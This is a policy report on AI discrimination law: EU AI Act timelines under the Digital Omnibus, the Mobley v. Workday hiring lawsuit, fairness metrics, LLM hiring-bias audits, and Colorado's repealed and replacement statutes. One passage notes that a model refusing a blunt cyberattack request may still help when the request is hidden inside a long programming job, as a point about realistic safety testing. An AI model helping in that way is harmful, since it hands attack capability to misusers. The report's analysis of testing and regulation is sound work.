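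In principle, systemic risk covers fairness too. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health, safety and security. A model used by thousands of employers could do such harm if it marked down applicants with foreign names. But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and weak models can discriminate too. Gardhouse and colleagues mention older language models that associated Muslims with violence, and CV-screening systems that disadvantaged applicants by sex and race. A developer could therefore argue that its model's bias is not specific to those capabilities and falls outside Article 55.

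The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance by other adequate means, but most of the relevant companies have signed. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
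- harmful manipulation of people

Discrimination is not one of the four named systemic risks. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they must assess and reduce a risk of discrimination only if they conclude that it meets the definition of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks. The Commission could challenge a developer that left discrimination out, but the developer decides first. Silva and Oduro found that most frontier companies' safety frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination, which suggests that few developers will include it voluntarily.

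One reasonable defence of the Code is that how a biased model harms people depends on its use, and a welfare office knows more about its claimants than the model's developer does. The high-risk rules place bias checks where the harm occurs, but nobody downstream could remove a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen.

Under this division of labour, the welfare office can't assess the risks to claimants without information from the company that built the ranking system, which in turn may need information from the developer of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the detailed disclosure requirements for models don't explicitly mention bias, although a general duty to give other companies the information they need to comply arguably covers it. The defence also depends on the high-risk rules, which will not apply until December 2027.

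### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and reached an agreement with member states' governments in May. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new schedule.

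| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses, such as unfair social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
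| Ban on AI that makes child abuse images or sexual images of people without consent | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For the welfare office, the postponed duties include risk management, the bias checks on data, human oversight and the impact assessment. The claimant's right to an explanation is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't start until December 2027, so the right probably has no effect before then.

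Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new start date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a developer that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, so the welfare office's claimants would be protected by then. A private bank's credit-scoring system has no such final deadline. The original Act had the same exemption, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it.

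The duties on frontier developers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office intends to try technical discussions first, as it did in the year before enforcement began. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

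Enforcement of the bans and the transparency rules also began in August 2026, mostly through national authorities. A claimant therefore has some protection under the Act. If the welfare office scored people on their social behaviour and treated them disproportionately badly as a result, it could be breaking the ban on social scoring.

When the high-risk rules do apply, which regulator supervises a system will depend on who built it. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the ranking system, the AI Office will supervise that company. If a different company builds the ranking system, a national authority will supervise that company. The welfare office answers to the national authority in both cases. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

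### Did safety come first?

The EU AI Act's duties for frontier models, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, began in August 2025. Its main duties against biased welfare, hiring and credit systems will begin 28 months later, in December 2027. Under the original schedule, the gap was one year.

But the Omnibus did not simply favour safety. It delayed the rules for AI in medical devices until August 2028, later than those for welfare systems, and moved AI in machinery from the Act's main rules to separate machinery rules. Its new ban on sexual images protects women in particular from a serious form of abuse, and the wider exception for sensitive data should help people find discrimination. Readiness explains the delays better than a preference for safety does, because frontier developers had a finished Code of Practice to follow, while the technical standards for high-risk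 systems were late.

The delays still affect people differently. A manufacturer of an AI medical device must already meet the EU's medical device rules before selling it. A benefit claimant can rely on discrimination law, but it mostly applies after the harm has occurred, and she may never learn that the system ranked her last. Data protection law gives her some protection in advance. It can require the benefits office to assess risks to her privacy, but not to carry out the AI Act's full set of bias checks.

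The Commission justified its proposal by citing problems that companies and other organisations had reported in consultations during 2025. According to the final regulation, the standards for how developers should comply were not ready, nor were many of the national authorities that would supervise them, and starting on time would have raised costs and led to different interpretations in different countries. The legislators added that they did not intend to lower the level of protection.

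Two objections seem strong. First, whatever the legislators intended, someone whom a biased system ranks last in early 2027 has less protection than the original Act would have given her. Second, governments caused part of the delay themselves by missing the Act's August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. Claimants and job applicants are less protected as a result, although they had no part in the delay.

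The Commission's case is stronger for some duties than for others. A developer might reasonably want a standard before it certifies that its data are free enough of bias, because "enough" could mean many things. An impact assessment depends much less on technical standards. The welfare office could already list the groups its system affects, decide how officials will check the rankings and set up a complaints procedure. It would lack some information from the developer, but a partial assessment would be more useful to claimants than none. The legislators could have kept the original date for Article 27, perhaps with simpler requirements, while giving developers more time.

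The Omnibus also changed how bodies that enforce equality law get evidence. They can get documents created under the AI Act by asking the market surveillance authority, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or deployer if necessary. This could help an equality body that lacks technical staff. But developers don't have to write most of the documents such a body would want until the high-risk rules start.

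### Access to AI's benefits

Even with every duty in force, the Act would do little about who benefits from AI. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish between unfair decisions by AI systems and unequal access to their capabilities. The Act has binding rules on decisions but addresses access mainly through non-binding provisions. It encourages developers to design for people with disabilities or little digital experience, invites voluntary codes of conduct, and urges member states to direct investment towards socially useful AI. The preamble mentions equal access as an ethical principle.

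Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make this omission more serious. A person with a good agent could have it search for jobs, negotiate bills and run a small business all day, and could spend the proceeds on a better agent. Someone who can't afford an agent, or whose language agents handle badly, would fall further behind.

The firmer provisions on access mostly help small companies, which get simpler paperwork and priority in regulatory "sandboxes", where developers can test a system under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus extended some of this help to somewhat larger firms and allowed the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole EU. These measures may reduce the dominance of the largest companies, but they don't give an unemployed person an AI agent or the skills to use one.

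Under Kaplow and Shavell's argument, the EU's member states would handle this problem, since they can tax AI profits and pay for training or access themselves. But this funding can't give people access to a model that its developer refuses to sell to the public.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the rules for general-purpose models "effectively silent" on that subject. Developers disclose their safety frameworks and risk assessments in broad terms but reveal little about who can use their models or how agents may concentrate power. Article 55 may even encourage unequal access, because a developer that must reduce the risk of cyberattacks can do so by supplying its model to only a few large companies. The Act gives excluded hospitals or small banks no right to request access. Even the Commission had to seek access to Claude Mythos Preview.

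## Mobley v. Workday: discrimination law applied to automated hiring

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a developer will have to check hiring software for bias before selling it. US federal discrimination law instead relies mostly on rejected applicants suing afterwards. The best-known such lawsuit over AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a San Francisco case against a company that supplies recruitment software to large employers. In nearly four years, the court has ruled on whom applicants can sue and what evidence they can demand, but not on whether the software discriminates.

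### Mobley's claims

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Derek Mobley's allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no human had read the application.

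Mobley's CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. He also alleges that Workday trained its tools on biased data, and that some employers required personality tests that put people with depression at a disadvantage. He sued in February 2023, mainly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (for race), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (which protects people aged 40 and over) and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

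Three more named plaintiffs have since joined him, and the case now covers sex discrimination too. One of the new plaintiffs has cancer and asthma, and Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing agreed, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, that hiring software was unlikely to detect either illness. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that software could infer illness from signs such as gaps in a work history. Lin let the revised claim go ahead in June, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

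Workday denies the allegations, saying that its technology looks only at qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, so the case rests on disparate impact. Mobley had offered no facts to suggest that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and a company can know that its product has a discriminatory effect without intending it.

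### When a software supplier counts as an employer

The federal statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software supplier is neither. Lin agreed that Workday isn't an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a supplier can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants.

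Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company plays no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some candidates and reject others. Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a supplier that secretly programs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers unaware of this would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, and without agent liability, nobody else would be either.

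That example makes a strong case for holding suppliers liable. Suppliers are also better placed to detect bias. A firm that interviews thirty people a year can't tell whether a tool is biased or its results are due to chance, while the developer could compare results across many customers if its contracts allowed it to.

Real products are harder to classify than a spreadsheet. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose an employer asks for experience with software that universities began teaching five years ago, and older applicants get low scores. The employer chose the criterion, but Workday's AI determined what counted as a match. Lin has deferred the question of how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences to a later stage of the case.

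In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law by people who live and apply for work elsewhere. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and the company is answerable for its own conduct there. California law could therefore protect applicants outside the state.

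### How applicants show disparate impact

Applicants must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice they blame, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

Suppose that 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply for similar jobs, and the software passes 400 of the younger group and 240 of the older. The pass rates are 40% and 24%, so the ratio between them is

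24% / 40% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The software would have to pass 80 more older applicants for the ratio to reach 0.8. The agencies wrote the test for race, sex and ethnicity, so it is only a convenient benchmark in an age case.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. If 10 of 25 younger applicants and 6 of 25 older ones pass, it is again 0.6, but chance could easily explain a gap of four people. If the pass rates are 50% and 45% among 100,000 applicants in each group, the ratio of 0.9 looks acceptable, yet 5,000 fewer older people pass, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. Small disparities can also accumulate. Three screening steps in a row, each with a ratio of 0.85, produce an overall ratio of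 about 0.61.

An employer can dispute these figures, for example by showing that many of the rejected applicants lacked a licence that the job requires. It can also accept the figures and justify the practice, which under Title VII means showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if they identify an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. An age case is easier for the employer, which need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

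To use either defence, the employer has to know what its software measures. Accurately predicting whom managers used to hire doesn't show that a model can predict who will do the job well. If the managers preferred young people, a model that copied their decisions more accurately would discriminate more against older applicants.

### Suing as a group

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits membership to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and that result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

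Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that some applicants weren't qualified. Lin replied that the applicants all share one question, which is whether the AI system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so even an applicant who would not have got the job can ask the court to stop the practice, though qualifications may affect damages. Workday also warned that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin did not accept that the scale of the alleged discrimination was a reason to notify fewer people.

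The court applied a lenient standard because the ruling's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify potential members. More than 15,000 people joined, a very small share of Workday's estimate, but many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI on them.

In March 2026 Lin held that the age discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims by job applicants, not just existing employees. Bussing considers Workday's arguments on this point weak, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere had already reached Workday's conclusion, so a higher court could still end the age claim.

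In September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked to bring class actions, which usually include people unless they opt out. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Who holds the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how the software scored them and which groups they belong to. Employers own most of those records. On 29 May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts give customers ownership of the data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs then argued that Workday possesses the data because they are stored on its servers. The court rejected this argument in July because the data are in password-protected accounts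 that Workday may not freely open (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). The plaintiffs can still pursue individual employers, but there are hundreds of them.

The May ruling also kept Workday's own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential. The company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday can therefore tell the press that it tests its products rigorously and still withhold the results from the plaintiffs. This protection is defensible because a company might not run tests if it expected them to become evidence against it. But the public can't rely on tests that are kept confidential. A frontier developer might try to keep its safety tests secret in the same way, unless a statute required it to disclose them.

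Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. These are fair points about the burden of proof, but they are little help in determining whether the software discriminates, because the records that could settle that question are missing.

Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. These accounts can't show whether the feature put older applicants at a disadvantage, because most applications fail anyway. Good evidence would compare how often older and younger people succeeded at each set of employers. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, published by Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), gives the plaintiffs'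 figures for 2024 as 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that average chance, the probability of failing 100 times in a row would have been about 1 in 2,700. That is suspicious, but some people apply for much more competitive jobs than others, and among millions of applicants many will have such a run without any discrimination. Lin accepted his record as enough to start a case, but proving the case will require data on groups.

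### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with complete data, the two sides could disagree about how a fair tool would behave. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who was studying software that predicts reoffending, published a formula that connects several measures of fairness:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For a hiring tool, the symbols mean the following:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
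- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people the tool passes who are qualified.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of qualified people the tool rejects.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unqualified people the tool passes.

The formula follows from counting. The tool correctly passes a fraction p × (1−FNR) of the group. Multiplying that fraction by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the fraction it passes by mistake, and dividing the result by 1−p, the unqualified fraction, gives the false-positive rate.

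Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for two groups of 1,000 applicants each, but half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B is.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Overall pass rate | 50% | 20% |

A qualified person has the same 80% chance of passing in either group, and those who pass are equally likely to be qualified in both. But an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. The tool also fails the four-fifths test badly, with a ratio of 0.4.

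The developer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by passing 160 of its unqualified applicants instead of 40. Then only half of the group B applicants who pass would be qualified, and the four-fifths ratio would still be 0.64. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 400 people from group B, twice as many as are qualified. When base rates differ, these three measures can all match across the two groups only in special cases, such as a tool that never passes an unqualified applicant.

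The base rates may be wrong. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and if "qualified" means "received good reviews", biased reviewers can make equally qualified groups appear to differ. Before accepting that the measures conflict, a court should therefore ask how anyone determined who was qualified.

Disparate-impact law doesn't require all the measures to match. If pass rates differ between groups, the employer must justify its criteria, and may keep them if it succeeds. Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so the developer in this example could not lower the cut-off for group B. It would have to find a better way to identify qualified people.

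### Audits of language models in hiring

Some hiring systems now use large language models, which researchers can test without access to an employer's records. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones. Earlier studies had suggested that simply instructing a model not to discriminate could remove racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, even though the models had been told not to discriminate. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of what the plaintiffs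 allege against Workday.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, examined two other tasks, summarising CVs and ranking applicants, by altering signs of race or gender. Meaningful changes in the summaries were more common when race was altered than when gender was, while rankings were highly sensitive to both. But rankings could change just as much after alterations unrelated to demographics. Some apparent discrimination may therefore be part of a wider unreliability, which would also worry someone using such a model to sort hospital patients.

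Neither audit tested Workday's products, and the models they did test date from 2025 or earlier. The most important result for regulation is that a model passed a simple test and then failed when the prompt looked more like real work. A law that only required developers to pass a bias test could encourage them to choose an easy one. Safety tests have the same weakness. A model that refuses a blunt request for help with a cyberattack might still help when the request is one step in a long, ordinary-looking programming job. Regulators need bias and safety tests that resemble actual use, and checks that continue after release.

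Karvonen and Marks also found a more robust remedy. They identified patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of performance. The correction worked in the realistic setting even though they had found the patterns using simple artificial examples. An employer that rents a model usually can't alter its internals, so the developer has to apply this remedy, which is another reason for the law to cover developers.

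### The executive order against disparate-impact enforcement

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), to stop using the disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency cited its own guidance on AI hiring tools, which the government later deleted.

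The order did not change the statutes, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action about three weeks after Trump signed the order.

Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact liability undermines equal treatment. They say an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal pass rates may quietly hire by race or sex to even them out, or drop a useful test because proving its value would cost too much. The example of groups A and B partly supports this argument, because a tool equally accurate for qualified people in both groups would still fail the four-fifths test, and its owner would have to pay lawyers and statisticians to defend it.

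Opponents reply that the law already lets employers keep criteria they can justify. They also argue that without disparate impact, the law could do little about practices that exclude people for no good reason but that nobody adopted out of prejudice. AARP, which represents older Americans, defended the theory in the Workday case, Law360 reports in *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

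For automated hiring, the opponents have the better argument. A developer can train a discriminatory model in good faith, and Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed for lack of evidence about Workday's motives. Hidden quotas are also easier to avoid with software, because a developer can compare several versions before anyone applies for a job and choose an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. The protection would also help a white man marked down by one of Karvonen and Marks's models, since he would find it just as hard to prove intent.

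The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, expected the order to lead to few or no new federal cases of this kind but more private lawsuits and state claims. States can also impose preventive duties, as Colorado did before repealing its law against algorithmic discrimination. But private plaintiffs are a poor replacement for the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint. According to Workday, more than three years after the case began, Mobley's expert still had no data on applicants' ages.

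## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and its repeal

Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get data from employers and their software supplier. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to look for discrimination even if no one sued. According to the National Law Review, it was the first state to enact broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI. The law never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with one that mainly gives people notice and a chance to contest individual decisions.

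### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty applied when a system made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

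Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, and a company could meet it and still end up with a system that discriminated. The Act set no maximum gap between groups. A company that carried out every task on the Act's list was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

Suppose a finance company with 200 employees buys a credit-scoring system and rejects everyone who scores below 620. A woman who moved to Colorado from Mexico three years ago scores 612. Her credit file wrongly records a missed payment, which lowers her score by 5 points. The model subtracts another 10 because her credit history is short, as it does for many immigrants.

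Under the 2024 Act, the system's developer would have had to tell the finance company how it had tested for discrimination, what biases it had looked for in the training data and what it had done about them. The finance company would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and check each year that the system was not causing discrimination. In that yearly check, the company might have found that the deduction for short histories fell mostly on immigrants and barely helped to predict who would repay. It would then have had a strong legal reason to change the model before using it on more applicants.

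If the finance company discovered that its system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A developer that learned of discrimination also had to warn the other companies known to be using the system. That duty would have helped with a problem in the Workday case, which is that a single employer may have too few applicants to notice a pattern of discrimination.

The applicant would have received notice before the decision. After the rejection, she could have learned the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and the kind and source of the data it used. She could have corrected the record of the missed payment and appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

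Individuals could not have sued under the Act, because only the attorney general could enforce it. The Act required companies to hand over their impact assessments only if the attorney general asked, and it gave the public no right to see them. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, and it counted a bank as compliant if the bank had already been examined under equally strict rules on AI. A careless company could have written a long assessment that found nothing, but the Act would still have required someone to check for discrimination.

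### From signature to repeal

The National Law Review reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on how to improve it, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 through a bill that GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, identifies as SB 25B-004.

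Many technology companies warned that the Act would make firms avoid doing business in Colorado, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Supporters, including unions and civil rights groups, argued in Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* that hidden algorithms decide who gets jobs, loans and medical care, often with no recourse for people who are turned down. In March 2026 a working group convened by Polis proposed a narrower law that would not require impact assessments, risk programmes or reports to the attorney general.

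Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force had to win in court.

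That order singled out Colorado's law, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This misdescribes the Act, which covered only *unlawful* differences. A lender could have kept using an accurate model that approved fewer people in one group if discrimination law allowed the practice. But the concern had some basis, because a lender unsure whether a court would accept its justification might have made the model less accurate to be safe.

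In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act. It argued that the Act violated its freedom of speech by pressing it to change what its models produce, and that the Act's duties were too vague to follow. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. It objected to a clause that excluded from algorithmic discrimination the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department argued that the state was penalising some race-conscious decisions while excusing others.

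The speech argument looks stronger against some parts of the Act than others. A duty to publish a statement about discrimination risks does compel speech, but rejecting a loan because of a score is a business decision of a kind states have long regulated. The Justice Department's objection had some merit, although the clause exempted companies only from the Colorado Act and could not protect them from federal discrimination law.

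The legislature passed a replacement before any court had settled these questions. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

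### What changed for the loan applicant

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar outputs for decisions about people. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a decision in a covered field. The covered fields are much the same as under the earlier law, but no longer include legal services.

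| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Checks by the deployer | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment, yearly review for discrimination | None, but it must keep compliance records for three years |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, data and limitations, plus bias testing and mitigation | Uses, data, known limitations and instructions |
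| Notice before the decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, type and source of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role, with details of the system and data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
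| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |

Under the 2026 Act, the applicant might see a link about automated decisions on the lender's website. Within 30 days of the rejection, she gets a letter describing the system's role and her rights. She asks for her data, finds the missed payment and has it corrected. Her score should now be 617, so the system would still reject her.

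She can then ask for human review, which the 2026 Act defines better than the old one did. The reviewer needs training, the power to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the score. The reviewer must also look at primary evidence, which might include her payslips, and must not simply defer to the system. A good reviewer could see that she is likely to repay the loan and approve it. However, the lender can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable, and reviewing a small loan may cost more than the lender would earn from it.

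Even a successful review doesn't help the next immigrant with a short credit history. If the deduction wrongly rejects 200 people a year and one in ten of them asks for a review, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will help only 20. The other 180 may never suspect an error, because their data were accurate. The old Act required the lender to look for that pattern. The lender can now use the system for years without comparing groups, though it still risks a lawsuit.

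Dropping the duty to give principal reasons matters more to job applicants than to borrowers. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles rejected loan applicants to specific reasons, and the 2026 Act lets a lender use one notice for both laws if it satisfies both. A rejected job applicant like Mobley generally has no such federal right.

The 2026 Act also improved the law by making explicit that developers as well as deployers may be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws, with fault divided between them. This should make it harder for a supplier to argue, as Workday did, that only its customers are responsible for a rejection, although a developer is liable only for uses it intended or agreed to. Another improvement is that the Act voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a powerful developer can't use its standard contract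 to pass the whole risk to a small lender.

The new law also applies to some organisations that were exempt from the heavier duties of the old one. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it covers non-profits and has no exemption for small organisations. Banks also lose their broad exemption, but most health-care providers and insurers are exempt from the new law's main requirements.

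The attorney general is again the only enforcer of the Act's own duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. The penalty can reach $20,000 per violation, according to GLACIS. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of the work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, but two extra days of work a week is very little for a law that covers lenders, employers, landlords and schools across the state.

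### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 Act leaves important details to rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The department published a draft on 11 August and an interim revision on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

Much of the argument concerns when software "materially influences" a decision. The August draft contained two competing tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The interim draft uses one of them and keeps a presumption from earlier drafts that a score influenced a decision if an official saw the score for a particular person and then made a decision consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the official independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) criticises the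 presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. If a loan officer would have rejected an application anyway, the score changed nothing, and a good officer will agree more often with a more accurate system. The objection is logically right, but the lender knows how its officers work and the applicant doesn't. Without some presumption, a lender could avoid the Act by saying that its staff always make up their own minds. Being covered is also much less burdensome than it would have been under the 2024 Act, because it leads to notices and reviews instead of a duty to prevent discrimination.

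The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply criteria people have fixed in advance. A lender's minimum credit score of 620 is such a criterion, but an applicant's score of 612, which falls short of it, comes from a model. Unless the exclusion distinguishes the minimum from the score, it would exempt a great deal of credit scoring.

Businesses also dislike several of the proposed disclosures. The interim draft would make a deployer name the sources of a person's data, including data brokers, and disclose the final score on request. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only categories of sources, that tracing every broker's own suppliers may be impossible, and that fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model behaves. The complaint about tracing is reasonable, but an applicant told only that her data came from "a credit reporting agency" wouldn't know where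 to correct a wrongly recorded missed payment, and the statute mentions "sources" separately from "categories". Fraudsters could also learn very little about a model from one person's score, though they might learn more from thousands.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, wants an exemption for companies that already send rejection notices under federal lending law. This would save money, particularly for lenders, by avoiding duplicate paperwork. However, the federal notices do not have to disclose that software influenced the decision or offer human review.

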